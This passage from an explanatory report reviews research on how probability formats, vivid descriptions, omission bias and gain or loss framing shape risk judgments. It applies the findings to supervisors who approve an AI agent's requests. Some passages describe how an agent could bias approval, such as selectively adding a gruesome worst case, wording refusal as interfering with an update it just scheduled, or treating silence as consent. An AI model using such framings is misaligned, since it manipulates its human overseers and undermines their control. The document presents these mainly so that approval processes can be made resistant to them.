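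These results don't show which format is misleading, because people might underestimate "5 in 100" and read "1 in 20" correctly. To find out, Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *"1-in-X" bias*, asked people for estimates on numerical scales. People overestimated the true figure by an average of 6.0 percentage points with 1-in-X ratios and 3.5 with other ratios. Those who were better with numbers made smaller errors overall, but the format affected them just as much. The 1-in-X format is also very common. Sirota and colleagues cite research in which 80% of family doctors preferred it for explaining prenatal risks.

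Overall, Ancker and colleagues count 16 findings for the 1-in-X effect and 6 against, and rate the evidence as strong.

### Why "1 in 50" seems likelier than "20 in 1,000"

In 2025, Savadori and Pighin tested two explanations for the 1-in-X effect in ten preregistered experiments (*Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*). One was that a single victim arouses more empathy than a group. But people reported no more empathy for "1 in 50" than for "20 in 1,000", and the effect was no larger among empathetic people or among those who wrote about how the risk would feel.

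The other explanation was that people can think of examples more easily for "1 in 50" and take this ease as a sign of frequency. Participants did find "1 in 50" easier to picture, but this advantage disappeared when they compared "3 in 50" with "60 in 1,000", so it seems to depend on the number one rather than on small numbers in general. Participants also said real-life examples of "1 in 50" came to mind more easily, although they took just as long to produce an example.

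Savadori and Pighin favor this second explanation, but their support for it is indirect. They tried to change how easily people could think of examples, by naming a familiar disease instead of an obscure one or by asking people to picture a group, but the effect stayed the same size. They have shown that the format feels easier, but not that this ease raises the estimates.

### When the two effects conflict

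*A methodological approach to ratio bias* illustrates the bias with "1 in 20" and "10 in 200", where the second should seem likelier. Sirota and Juanchich used the same pair in their third experiment but expected the first to seem likelier. They found almost no difference, which would happen if both effects occurred and roughly cancelled out.

Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon propose that ratio bias usually appears when people compare two ratios side by side, and the 1-in-X effect when they judge a single ratio. By this rule, a supervisor who reads about one plan would overreact to "1 in 20", while a supervisor comparing two plans would overreact to the ratio with the larger numerator.

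The rule has exceptions in both directions. Jie's participants each judged a single rate, yet those shown larger numerators still saw more risk. Pighin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people compared two charity campaigns and gave more to the one that cut deaths "from 1 in 181 to 1 in 667" than to the one that cut them "from 55 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000". Perhaps the jump from 181 to 667 looked bigger than the drop from 55 to 15.

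*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) compared several formats in one experiment. Relative to a percentage, perceived risk was 11 points higher for "x in 100", 13 points higher for "x in 1,000" and 30 points higher for "1 in x". If that is typical, changing the denominator from 100 to 1,000 matters much less than fixing the numerator at one, at least for the range of risks tested. The gap may narrow for very small risks, where the x in "1 in x" is large.

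### Using one format throughout

An approver can't reliably correct for two opposing effects, so it is better to remove the differences that cause them. Bonner and colleagues recommend that patient decision aids use the same denominator and format for every option, state the period each figure covers, and avoid 1-in-X ratios. They prefer denominators of about 100 to 10,000 because people understand and remember the smaller numbers better. They consider a single number, such as a percentage, even easier for comparing options.

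These recommendations come from a panel of experts, not from a trial that tested them together. The advice on denominators has the most direct support. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) found that people calculate better with rates that share a denominator.

Suppose an agent describes the risk of an outage under three maintenance plans, each with a constant risk over time:

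| | As first written | Chance of an outage within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 in 25 this month | 4.0% |
| Plan B | 12% over three months | 4.2% |
| Plan C | 0.3% a day | 8.6% |

Plan C has the smallest number in the first column but the largest risk. Few supervisors would calculate 1 − 0.997³⁰ themselves, so the agent should do it for them.

Bonner and colleagues also recommend saying whom or what a probability applies to. In their example, a doctor tells a patient that an antidepressant has a 30–50% chance of causing a sexual problem, meaning that 30–50% of patients will have one, but she thinks she will have trouble in 30% of her sexual encounters. "This script has a 5% chance of failure" is ambiguous in the same way, because it could mean that the script fails on 5% of runs, fails on 5% of records, or has a 5% chance of never working at all.

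### Feelings in place of probabilities

A consistent format helps little if the approver ignores the probability. People often judge how risky something is by how they feel about it, a shortcut that Paul Slovic and colleagues named the affect heuristic. In experiments that Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others published in 2000, people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits liked it more and so judged its risks as smaller, though they had read nothing new about the risks. An agent that spends a page on a plan's benefits may make the plan seem less risky in the same way.

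Probability neglect is a more specific claim: people react to how bad an outcome is with little regard to how likely it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked students how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
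| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Ordinary probability weighting accounts for the first row. With the 1992 prospect-theory parameters, the payment x that feels as bad as a chance p of losing $20 is:

```
v(−x) = w⁻(p) · v(−20),  so  x = 20 · w⁻(p)^(1/0.88)

p = 1%:    20 × 0.0397^(1/0.88)  ≈  $0.51
p = 99%:   20 × 0.9451^(1/0.88)  ≈  $18.76
```

The same weights don't fit the second row. If avoiding a 99% chance of the shock is worth $10, they imply that avoiding a 1% chance should be worth about 27 cents, but people offered $7. They seem to have offered that much mostly to escape the idea of a shock.

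The pattern was similar for pleasant outcomes. Students valued a 1% chance of a $500 coupon for a trip to Europe at $20 and the same chance of a $500 tuition coupon at $5. When the chance was 99%, they valued the tuition coupon slightly more ($478 against $450).

The best-known experiment in the paper failed to replicate. Of 40 students, 30% preferred a kiss from their favorite film star to $50 when either was certain, and 65% preferred the kiss when either had a 1% chance. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this in *Many Labs 2* with about 7,200 people and found a tiny difference in the opposite direction (d = −0.08, compared with 0.74 originally). The replication concerned hypothetical kisses and didn't directly test the electric shock result, but it is a reason to treat the whole set of small experiments with caution.

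McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, also dispute the emotional explanation. Dollars are numbers, so people can easily combine them with a probability. A shock or a holiday has no number attached, so people may neglect the probability of such outcomes whether or not they find them frightening. If so, putting a dollar cost on the worst case could help an approver take its probability into account, even when the approver isn't upset.

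### Paying to remove a cancer risk

The law professor Cass Sunstein tested the role of fear more directly in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He asked law students the most they would pay to remove arsenic from drinking water that carried a small risk of cancer. Some read only that the cancer was fatal, and others read that it was gruesome and intensely painful. These are the mean answers, with medians in brackets:

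| Risk removed | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 ($25) | $133 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |

A tenfold larger risk quadrupled the median payment when the description was plain but didn't change it when the description was gruesome. The mean still rose in the gruesome case, so people hadn't ignored the probability completely, but they responded to it less.

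The higher payments in the right-hand column are not a mistake in themselves, because a painful death is worse than an unspecified one. The evidence for neglect is that payments in that column rose less steeply with the risk. Nobody came close to paying ten times as much, perhaps because the two risks differ only in a long denominator and a reader who skims the zeros will treat them alike, as discussed in the first half of this section. Skimming should have affected both columns, though, so it can't explain the difference between them. The groups were also small, and no large replication of this experiment seems to exist.

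### Refusing a good plan or buying a costly precaution

Suppose that moving a company's database to new storage would save $40,000, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the customer records at a cost of $5 million. The average loss is 0.0001 × $5,000,000, or $500, so the plan is a good one. Now suppose the agent adds an accurate description of the worst case, with customers locked out of their accounts, engineers working through the night and the company's name in the news. A supervisor who reacts to that description may refuse the plan and give up $40,000 to avoid an average loss of $500.

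The same paragraph can also make a supervisor more likely to approve a request. If the agent offers a $20,000 safeguard that would prevent the disaster, the supervisor may approve it with relief, even though it costs forty times what it saves on average. A proposer who wants approval therefore has a reason to leave the paragraph out of the first request and include it in the request for the safeguard.

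The experiments by Pighin and colleagues come close to the second case, since losing a few pence for certain is like paying for insurance. A certain loss of 6 pence was larger than the lottery's average loss, but 45% still chose it when the risk was given as "1 in 20", compared with 27% when it was given as "5 in 100". At 7 pence, the format no longer mattered.

A more concrete description had a larger effect than the format. When the lottery was described simply as a chance of losing, 68% of people accepted it. When Pighin and colleagues described a ticket coming out of a bowl, 38% did. When people saw a picture of all the tickets, most of them winning ones, 57% accepted. These figures come from separate studies run at different times, so differences between the participants may have contributed.

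Stories about individuals have a similar effect. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that anecdotes about people who suffered a side effect make it seem more likely, even when the correct statistic is given alongside them. In their review, only three kinds of presentation had moderate or strong evidence of affecting behavior or intentions: anecdotes, 1-in-X ratios, and gain or loss framing.

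In *Too Worried to Judge*, participants rated breast cancer as more severe but less likely than hypertension, and made stronger recommendations about it. This does not by itself show probability neglect, because recommendations should take severity into account. They would be evidence of neglect only if they failed to change when the probability did.

### When an unlikely disaster deserves attention

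A stated probability is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an argument gives a very small probability of disaster, the chance that the argument is wrong may matter more than the figure it produces. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has misjudged the migration, and that the risk of disaster would then be 10%:

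```
P(disaster) = P(sound) · P(disaster | sound) + P(wrong) · P(disaster | wrong)
            = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1
            ≈ 0.0011, or about 0.11%
```

The real risk is then eleven times the stated one, and the average loss rises from $500 to about $5,500. That still doesn't justify a $20,000 safeguard, but the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of such an error is above about 4%. A supervisor who approves it after reading "1 in 10,000" may reasonably doubt the agent.

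This reasoning can even defend people who react about the same to different stated probabilities. If the agent had put the risk at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the calculated total would fall by only 8%, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the agent is wrong. Sunstein's students might have thought that nobody can tell a one-in-a-million cancer risk from one ten times larger. It is harder to see why a gruesome description would make them trust the figures less. The defence also fails for the electric shock, because the chances were 1% and 99%, and no plausible error could make them nearly equal.

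Irreversible harm gives a separate reason for caution, because delay may keep a choice open until more is known. Sunstein himself argues in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) for paying something extra to avoid irreversible losses. Suppose the migration would save $40,000 a year, so that a week's delay costs about $770, and a week of testing would reveal any flaw that could destroy the records. At the agent's stated risk, the test would save $500 on average, which is less than the delay costs. With a 1% chance that the agent is wrong, it would save about $5,500 and be worth the wait. If the company could restore the records from a backup within an hour, the loss would be far below $5 million and the supervisor could approve the migration at once.

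## Action, inaction and the stated cost of refusing

People tend to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting, which psychologists call omission bias. Approving a plan usually feels like acting, and refusing it feels like leaving things alone, even though refusal can do as much harm. A supervisor who blocks a security update, for example, can lose as many customer records as one who approves a faulty update. A proposer can take advantage of omission bias by describing approval as a way of leaving things alone, or try to overcome it by stating the harm refusal will cause.

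### Omission bias and three similar tendencies

Several other tendencies make people reluctant to change things, and they don't always favour the same choice. Suppose a company's reporting service is running, but its licence will expire on Friday unless someone renews it, as the team has done every year.

| Tendency | What people favour | Likely effect on the licence decision |
|---|---|---|
| Omission bias | Harm from not acting over equal harm from acting | Let the licence expire, if either choice could hurt customers |
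| Status quo bias | The present state of affairs | Renew, because the service is running now |
| Default effect | Whatever happens if nobody answers | Let it expire, unless someone has switched on automatic renewal |
| Regret over unusual acts | The routine choice, because a bad result feels worse after a departure from routine | Renew, because the team always does |

In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), citing a review by Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, warn against treating terms such as status quo bias, default effect and omission bias as interchangeable. But real decisions often mix these tendencies. In one of their examples, drivers in Pennsylvania had a full right to sue after an accident and could give up part of it for cheaper insurance, and 75% kept the full right. In New Jersey, drivers had a limited right and could pay more for the full one, and only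 20% did. Drivers also kept the existing arrangement if they did nothing, so these figures can't separate status quo bias from a default effect or omission bias.

Experiments can isolate the effect of the status quo by labelling one option as the existing one. Xiao and colleagues repeated four scenarios from the 1988 paper that introduced status quo bias, using samples of 311 and 316 Americans. The label made an option more popular in questions about a budget, an investment portfolio and a college job, but they found little support for an effect on the choice of car colour. The bias appeared even though the original scenarios ruled out switching costs, which can be a good reason to keep an existing option, as can its track record.

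### The vaccination problem

In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied omission bias by asking about a child who could die of flu without a vaccine or of side effects with one. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, report that people clearly preferred not to vaccinate, even when that was as dangerous as vaccinating or more so. With some invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

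```
Deaths per 10,000 children

Without the vaccine:  10 from flu
With the vaccine:      5 from side effects, none from flu
```

A parent who refuses this vaccine accepts twice the risk of death. Later research found a similar preference in real vaccination decisions.

Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb doubted that these results showed a general bias. Some people may refuse to consider any option that could kill a child, regardless of how the odds compare. Many of the experiments also asked people to trade one probability against another, rather than the simpler question of whether they would vaccinate. And some researchers suspected the effect depended on people seeing the act and the omission side by side.

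### A tennis player and an eyewitness

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) avoided the first two problems by using everyday stories and simple ratings. In one story, John is about to play a tennis final against Ivan, a much better player. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house dressing contains it. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while Ivan orders it. Ivan gets a stomach ache in both cases. In the other story, Ellen sees a car accident that was her neighbour's fault. She either tells the police that the other driver caused it or tells them nothing.

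The 57 people in the original experiment read all the endings. Jamison and colleagues repeated it with 313 Americans, who each read only one ending of each story, so nobody could compare the act with the omission. Their participants rated how immoral the behaviour was and, as imaginary jurors, decided how much compensation the victim should get. They also rated whether John or Ellen understood the effect of the behaviour and intended it. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for acting than for not acting, in standard deviations:

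| Rating | Tennis story | Eyewitness story |
|---|---|---|
| Immorality | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Compensation | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Understood the effect | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Intended the effect | 0.28 | 0.58 |

A difference of 0.45 is moderate. If ratings follow a bell curve, then about 62% of the time a random person who read about the act would judge it more harshly than a random person who read about the omission would judge the omission.

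However, participants thought that John and Ellen would regret their behaviour slightly more if they had said nothing, although studies usually find that people regret a bad outcome more when they acted. Perhaps participants thought John would regret not doing more to win, or assumed that someone who harms others deliberately feels little remorse. Either way, omission bias in moral judgment doesn't seem to depend on regret over acting.

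*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) pooled 49 effects from 21 samples. The average effect was g = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be anywhere from small to large. Some tests suggested publication bias, but the effect remained after most corrections for it.

The average probably overstates how much omission bias affects approvals. Yeung and colleagues found stronger effects for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, and approving a plan is a decision. A supervisor might think it worse to cause an outage than to let one happen, and still approve an update that makes outages rarer. Yeung and colleagues also found signs, though from too few studies to be sure, that the bias depends on whether a person has a responsible role and whether the judgment is about oneself or someone else.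 Both could matter for a supervisor.

### When acting really is worse

Judging an act more harshly than an omission is not always a mistake. Many people believe, perhaps after careful thought, that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Acts and omissions can also differ in what they cause. If John says nothing and Ivan orders the house dressing, Ivan would have been just as ill if John had stayed at home. In another version, Ivan orders Italian dressing and John talks him out of it, so Ivan would have been fine without John.

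Ellen's two choices also differ, because one is a lie to the police. An act can also be better evidence of a person's intentions than a failure to act. Jamison and colleagues' participants saw more intent in the acts, so some of them may have been judging what kind of person John or Ellen was.

These points are weaker when the approver cares only about outcomes. Suppose a bug will corrupt 100 customer records this month, and the only fix will corrupt 40 as it runs. A supervisor who only wants as few corrupted records as possible should approve the fix. If she refuses because she would have caused the damage to those 40, 60 more records will be corrupted, which is worse by her own standard.

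She may have other reasons to refuse. The estimate of 100 might come from months of logs and the estimate of 40 from a single test, so the fix could turn out to be more dangerous. She might also expect more blame for an approval that goes wrong than for a refusal that does, which gives her a personal reason to refuse even if the fix would be better for the company.

### Wording the same plan as an act or an omission

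The agent that manages the reporting service thinks the company no longer needs it. It could ask the supervisor to "approve the shutdown" or announce that it will "let the service lapse unless you object". These differ in two ways, which the following table separates:

| | Service ends only if the supervisor approves | Service ends unless the supervisor objects |
|---|---|---|
| Worded as an act | "Approve shutting down the reporting service on Friday?" | "I will shut down the reporting service on Friday unless you object." |
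| Worded as an omission | "Approve letting the reporting service lapse on Friday?" | "I will let the reporting service lapse on Friday unless you object." |

If shutting down a service only means not renewing its licence, "shutting it down" and "letting it lapse" describe the same plan. A supervisor who approves one and refuses the other shows a framing effect. Omission bias predicts that she will be more comfortable with letting the service lapse, particularly if some customers still use it.

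Asking supervisors to object to a shutdown instead of approving it changes what happens if they don't reply, so it is not a framing effect. If more shutdowns go ahead under "unless you object", some of the supervisors may never have read the message. To test whether its approvers respond to wording, an organisation should therefore keep the rule about silence the same. It should also set that rule itself, since an agent that can treat silence as consent doesn't need persuasive wording.

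An agent can instead word its request so that refusing sounds like taking action. "Do you want to cancel tonight's scheduled update?" suggests that the update is already under way and that the supervisor would be interfering by stopping it, even if the agent scheduled it a minute earlier.

People can also judge two actions differently when both have the same result. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (Ziano, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes someone who controls a database of patients waiting for organ transplants and wants to keep a former alcoholic from getting the next liver. He can lower that patient's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. Both put the patient in the same place in the queue, but people judged it worse to lower the patient's score. The effect was small among 314 Americans (d = 0.24) and larger among 46 students in Hong Kong (d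 = 0.55). Likewise, an agent could propose to "prioritise all other customers" instead of slowing down one customer's requests. This sounds kinder but has the same result for that customer.

### Benefits of approving and costs of refusing

Goal framing changes the reason given for approving. An agent proposing to install a security patch could write "approving prevents the outage" or "refusing leaves you exposed".

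These two sentences don't state the same facts. The first suggests that an outage is coming and that the patch will certainly stop it. The second suggests only that an outage is possible, and a reader can't tell how much the patch would help. A pair with the same facts would be:

- "If you approve, the chance of an outage this month will fall from 3% to 1%."
- "If you refuse, the chance of an outage this month will stay at 3% instead of falling to 1%."

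Experiments on goal framing mostly use health messages. O'Keefe and Jensen (2009), in *The Relative Persuasiveness of Gain-Framed and Loss-Framed Messages*, give a typical pair: having regular mammograms increases a woman's chances of detecting breast cancer early, and not having them reduces those chances. They also point out that both gain-framed and loss-framed messages can mention either a good outcome or a bad one. "Approving keeps the service running" and "approving prevents an outage" both give a benefit of approving, but only the second mentions an outage. An experiment that compared "approving keeps the service running" with "refusing leaves you exposed to an outage" would change both the frame and the kind of outcome mentioned.

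The broadest estimate comes from O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*. They compared gain and loss messages using 165 effects from 50,780 people, and found an average correlation of r = 0.016, where a positive number favours gain messages. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.003 to 0.035, includes no difference at all. For a yes-or-no decision, r has a fairly simple meaning if the two groups are equal in size and about half of all participants say yes:

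```
r ≈ share saying yes after the gain message − share saying yes after the loss message

r = 0.016:  about 50.8% − 49.2%
```

The average effect could be near zero even if individual messages had large effects in both directions, so O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect of a new message would probably fall. It runs from −0.149 to 0.180. With approval near 50%, a loss message might therefore raise acceptance by 15 points in one case and lower it by 18 in another.

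### Detection and prevention

According to one popular theory, loss messages should work better for encouraging people to check for a disease, and gain messages for encouraging them to prevent one. The reasoning is that checking is risky because the result may be bad news, while prevention is safe, and prospect theory holds that people take more risks when they face losses. An agent following this theory would describe the harm of refusing a security audit, but the benefit of approving a patch.

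The reasoning fits prospect theory only loosely. In the disease problem, the risky option is a gamble with stated probabilities. Screening is risky mainly in the sense that it is frightening, since a mammogram doesn't give a woman cancer, and finding a tumour early makes her less likely to die of it.

O'Keefe and Jensen tested the detection half of the theory using 53 studies with 9,145 participants. Loss messages had a tiny advantage (r = −0.039). When they separated the studies by disease, the advantage was statistically significant only for breast cancer.

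O'Keefe and Jensen had already found an equally small advantage for gain messages about prevention, mostly from messages about dental hygiene. Latimer, Salovey and Rothman (2007), in *The Effectiveness of Gain-Framed Messages for Encouraging Disease Prevention Behavior*, responded that newer approaches could still make framed messages more effective. Gallagher and Updegraff (2011), in *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, then analysed behaviour separately from attitudes and intentions. Gain messages changed prevention behaviour more than loss messages did (r = 0.083), especially for skin cancer prevention, smoking and exercise. The frame had no effect on attitudes or intentions, or in studies of detection.

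*Effects of Message Framing on Cancer Prevention and Detection Behaviors* (Ainiwaer, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 24 randomised trials of cancer messages and found almost the reverse. It also found no effect of framing on attitudes or intentions, but in the six trials that measured screening for breast or cervical cancer, the odds of being screened were about a quarter lower after a gain message than after a loss message (odds ratio 0.76, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.90). The review had no data on prevention behaviour.

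Ainiwaer and colleagues report odds ratios of 0.76 within six months and 0.73 afterwards, so the estimated advantage of loss messages was about the same size in both periods. Only the earlier result was significant. The later estimate was less precise, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.11. They conclude from this difference in significance that the advantage fades with time, but their figures don't really show that.

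*The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination* (2012) found no significant difference between gain- and loss-framed messages across 32 comparisons and 11,814 people, although vaccination should be an easy case for the theory because it prevents disease. Perhaps some people see vaccines as risky, as in Ritov and Baron's problem, but the theory is not much help to someone writing a message if they must first find out what each reader considers risky.

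The largest of these health syntheses is a preprint, *Effects of Positive-Negative Message Framing on Health-Related Attitudes, Intentions, and Behaviors*, which covers 350 studies from 72 countries. It found a very small advantage for negative messages about detection (g = −0.08) and only tentative evidence of an advantage for positive messages about prevention.

Here are the main estimates on a common scale, again assuming that about half of people accept:

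| Messages about | Source | Estimate | Approximate difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | O'Keefe and Hoeken | r = 0.016 | 2 points in favour of gain |
| Detecting disease | O'Keefe and Jensen | r = −0.039 | 4 points in favour of loss |
| Detecting disease | The 350-study preprint | g = −0.08 | 4 points in favour of loss |
| Breast and cervical screening, behaviour only | Ainiwaer and colleagues | Odds ratio 0.76 | 7 points in favour of loss |
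| Preventing disease, behaviour only | Gallagher and Updegraff | r = 0.083 | 8 points in favour of gain |

The differences are in the directions the theory predicts, but they are small. The two largest come from reviews that left out unpublished work, whereas O'Keefe and Jensen also searched for dissertations. Those two reviews also analysed behaviour separately, which could instead explain their larger effects.

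The largest difference in the preprint was between cultures. Loss messages did better among people from non-Western, collectivist or "survival-oriented" cultures (g = −0.28 to −0.29), and gain messages may have a slight advantage in Western, individualist ones (g = 0.09). If this difference is real, the same wording could help in one of a company's offices and hurt in another where supervisors have a different cultural background. But studies from different countries also differ in their topics and methods, and the preprint recommends experiments that separate these influences.

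### Does a loss-framed reason raise acceptance?

A loss message can change how people feel without changing what they do. *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?* combined 25 comparisons and found that gain messages produced more positive emotion (d = 0.31) and loss messages more negative emotion (d = 0.22). Loss messages don't seem to anger people more than gain messages do. *Message effects on psychological reactance* found almost no difference, though only six comparisons measured anger. Language that threatened people's freedom to choose did increase anger (r = 0.21). An agent that writes "you must approve this now" is therefore more likely to irritate the supervisor than one that calmly describes the downsides of refusing.

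On this evidence, describing a loss from refusing instead of a benefit of approving does not reliably raise acceptance. The best general estimate is a drop of about 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. For something like a security audit, the detection studies suggest an increase of perhaps 4 to 7 points, if people respond to audits as they do to medical screening. Nobody in these studies was approving a plan for an organisation, so even that estimate is a guess.

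These experiments compare two ways of giving a reason. They don't measure the effect of telling someone about a downside of refusing that they wouldn't otherwise have known about. That effect could be much larger, because a supervisor who reads only "Approve the patch?" may assume that refusing is safe. Stating the downside might also weaken omission bias by making it obvious that refusing is a choice with known effects, though none of the experiments described here tested this.

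Adding evidence is more likely to persuade than changing the frame. Of the 30 message design choices O'Keefe and Hoeken examined, only two had prediction intervals that excluded zero. One was giving more evidence instead of less, which had an average effect of r = 0.225 and a prediction interval from 0.040 to 0.395. For the patch, this could mean giving the outage risk with and without the patch and explaining where both figures come from.

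## Rare failures and people who approve repeatedly

Most of the experiments described so far gave people a stated probability and asked for a single decision. A supervisor who approves an AI agent's requests every day also has a record of how earlier requests turned out. People tend to give small stated probabilities too much weight, but when they learn the odds from outcomes they have seen, they often choose as if they gave rare events too little weight. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

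Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested whether 100 students in Israel chose differently when they read the odds than when they learned them from experience. Half read the payoffs and probabilities of two options. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice for real money. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, but 72% of the students who had clicked the buttons took it, compared with 36% of those who had read the odds.

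Experience also made a rare win less attractive. When the options were a certain gain of 3 and a 10% chance of winning 32, 48% of readers and 20% of clickers took the gamble. Each percentage comes from 25 people, but the differences went in the predicted direction in all six problems and averaged 36 percentage points.

Later studies mostly found smaller gaps. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 points. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and the other risky, and almost zero when both were risky. The 20-point figure is therefore more relevant to supervisors who know exactly what they will lose by refusing, and the near-zero figure to those for whom refusing is also risky.

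### Why experience can hide a rare event

The simplest cause is that people don't see enough outcomes. Hertwig and colleagues' participants typically clicked only 15 times across both buttons. They chose a gamble with a rare bad outcome 92% of the time when they had seen that outcome less often than its probability implied, and 50% of the time when they had seen it at least as often as expected. In the studies Wulff and colleagues pooled, participants stopped before seeing every possible outcome in 36% of trials. *Beware of black swans* (de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "Black Swan effect" for the extreme case, in which people ignore the rare event completely.

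People may also give more weight to recent outcomes, which would effectively shrink an already small sample. About half of the earlier studies found this, but Wulff and colleagues found it only where participants decided when to stop clicking. That choice may have produced the pattern, because someone who stops after a run of good results will have good results at the end of their record even if they weighted every result equally. A supervisor doesn't usually decide when an agent's requests stop, so this evidence is a weak basis for expecting supervisors to give the most weight to their latest approvals.

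Small samples don't explain everything. Wulff and colleagues picked out trials in which the outcomes people saw closely matched the true probabilities, and a gap remained in five of the six problems they could check. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, looked for the remaining causes by giving 198 people the odds in different ways. The odds depended on the colours in a deck of cards:

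| How participants learned the odds | Possible cause this tests |
|---|---|
| Read the percentages | None, as this is the comparison group |
| Saw all 40 cards, knew it was the full deck, and had a record on the screen | Seeing cards instead of percentages |
| The same, but without the record | Memory |
| Saw all 40 cards with a record, but didn't know it was the full deck | Uncertainty about the true odds |
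| The same, but saw only 18 cards | Samples that misrepresent the odds |

The overall gap was 9.4 points. The only cause with a significant effect by itself was seeing a sample where the rare colour came up too seldom. There was some sign of a further gap when people had to remember the cards.

Cubitt and colleagues also used the choices to estimate how much weight people gave each probability. People generally gave rare events too much weight whenever the cards they saw matched the true odds, as people do when they read the odds as percentages. A group can therefore act as if rare events hardly matter, even though its members overweight the rare events they have seen, because many of them have seen too few.

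Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, reached a different conclusion about the weights. Some of their participants clicked buttons, some saw a record of another person's clicks, and some read the same frequencies as exact probabilities. About a third of the gap came from having to infer the odds from a sample, and the rest from doing the clicking. With their median estimates, the prospect-theory weighting formula gives a 10% chance these weights:

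```
Read as a probability (γ = 0.78):       about 15%
Seen in another person's record (0.94): about 11%
Experienced by clicking (1.22):         about 6%
```

The 95% confidence interval for the clicking estimate runs from 0.97 to 1.64, which narrowly includes 1, the value at which the weight would be exactly 10%. Earlier results are also mixed. Wulff and colleagues counted 12 analyses that found underweighting in decisions from experience and 14 that found overweighting. The evidence that small samples often miss rare events is much clearer than the evidence that experience changes how people weigh the events they do see.

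### Fifty approvals without a failure

Suppose 1% of an agent's database scripts fail, independently of each other, and a supervisor has approved 50 of them. The chance that none has failed is:

```
P(no failure in n approvals) = (1 − p)^n

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605, or 60.5%
```

If 100 supervisors each approved 50 scripts, about 60 of them would have a perfect record. The rest would have seen failures at a rate of at least 2%, double the true rate or more. The table shows how much weight each supervisor would give to a failure if they took their own record at face value and then weighted it with the 1992 prospect-theory parameters:

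| Failures seen in 50 approvals | Chance of seeing this many | Apparent failure rate | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 30.6% | 2% | 6.2% |
| 2 or more | 8.9% | 4% or more | 9.7% or more |

A supervisor who had only read that 1% of scripts fail would give failure a weight of about 4%. Most supervisors relying on experience would be less cautious than that, and the rest would be more cautious. Real supervisors are unlikely to treat failure as impossible after 50 successes, so the zero in the first row is an exaggeration.

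A record of 50 successes and no failures is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it may seem. Klingebiel and Zhu measure how confident a sample should make someone, starting by assuming that every failure rate is equally likely. By that measure, a supervisor with this record should be only about 40% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Even if the rate were 5.8%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 50 cases.

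Sharing records helps a lot. Twenty supervisors who had each approved 50 scripts would have seen about ten failures between them, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 23,000. But supervisors can only share the failures they notice. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. A script that exposes a password might look like a success for months.

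### A written warning and a safe record

An agent could tell the supervisor that 1% of scripts fail. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, studied what people do when they have both a warning and their own experience. Participants chose between two buttons 100 times. One always paid 10 cents, and the other paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Some read a warning about this loss before starting, and others read it after 50 rounds, along with a statement that the risk had been there from the beginning.

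By the second half of the experiment, everyone had read the warning. In a version that showed what both buttons paid in every round, the people in the analysis had also all seen the same safe outcomes. Yet those warned late chose the risky button 80% of the time, compared with 53% for those warned at the start. When the experimenters delayed any loss until the end, the figures were 71% and 46%.

The risky button paid more on average, so choosing it wasn't a mistake. But the same information affected people differently depending on when they received it, which is evidence of a problem. Barron and colleagues attribute 10–30% of the difference to people repeating the choices they had made before the warning, and the rest to people giving an early warning more weight.

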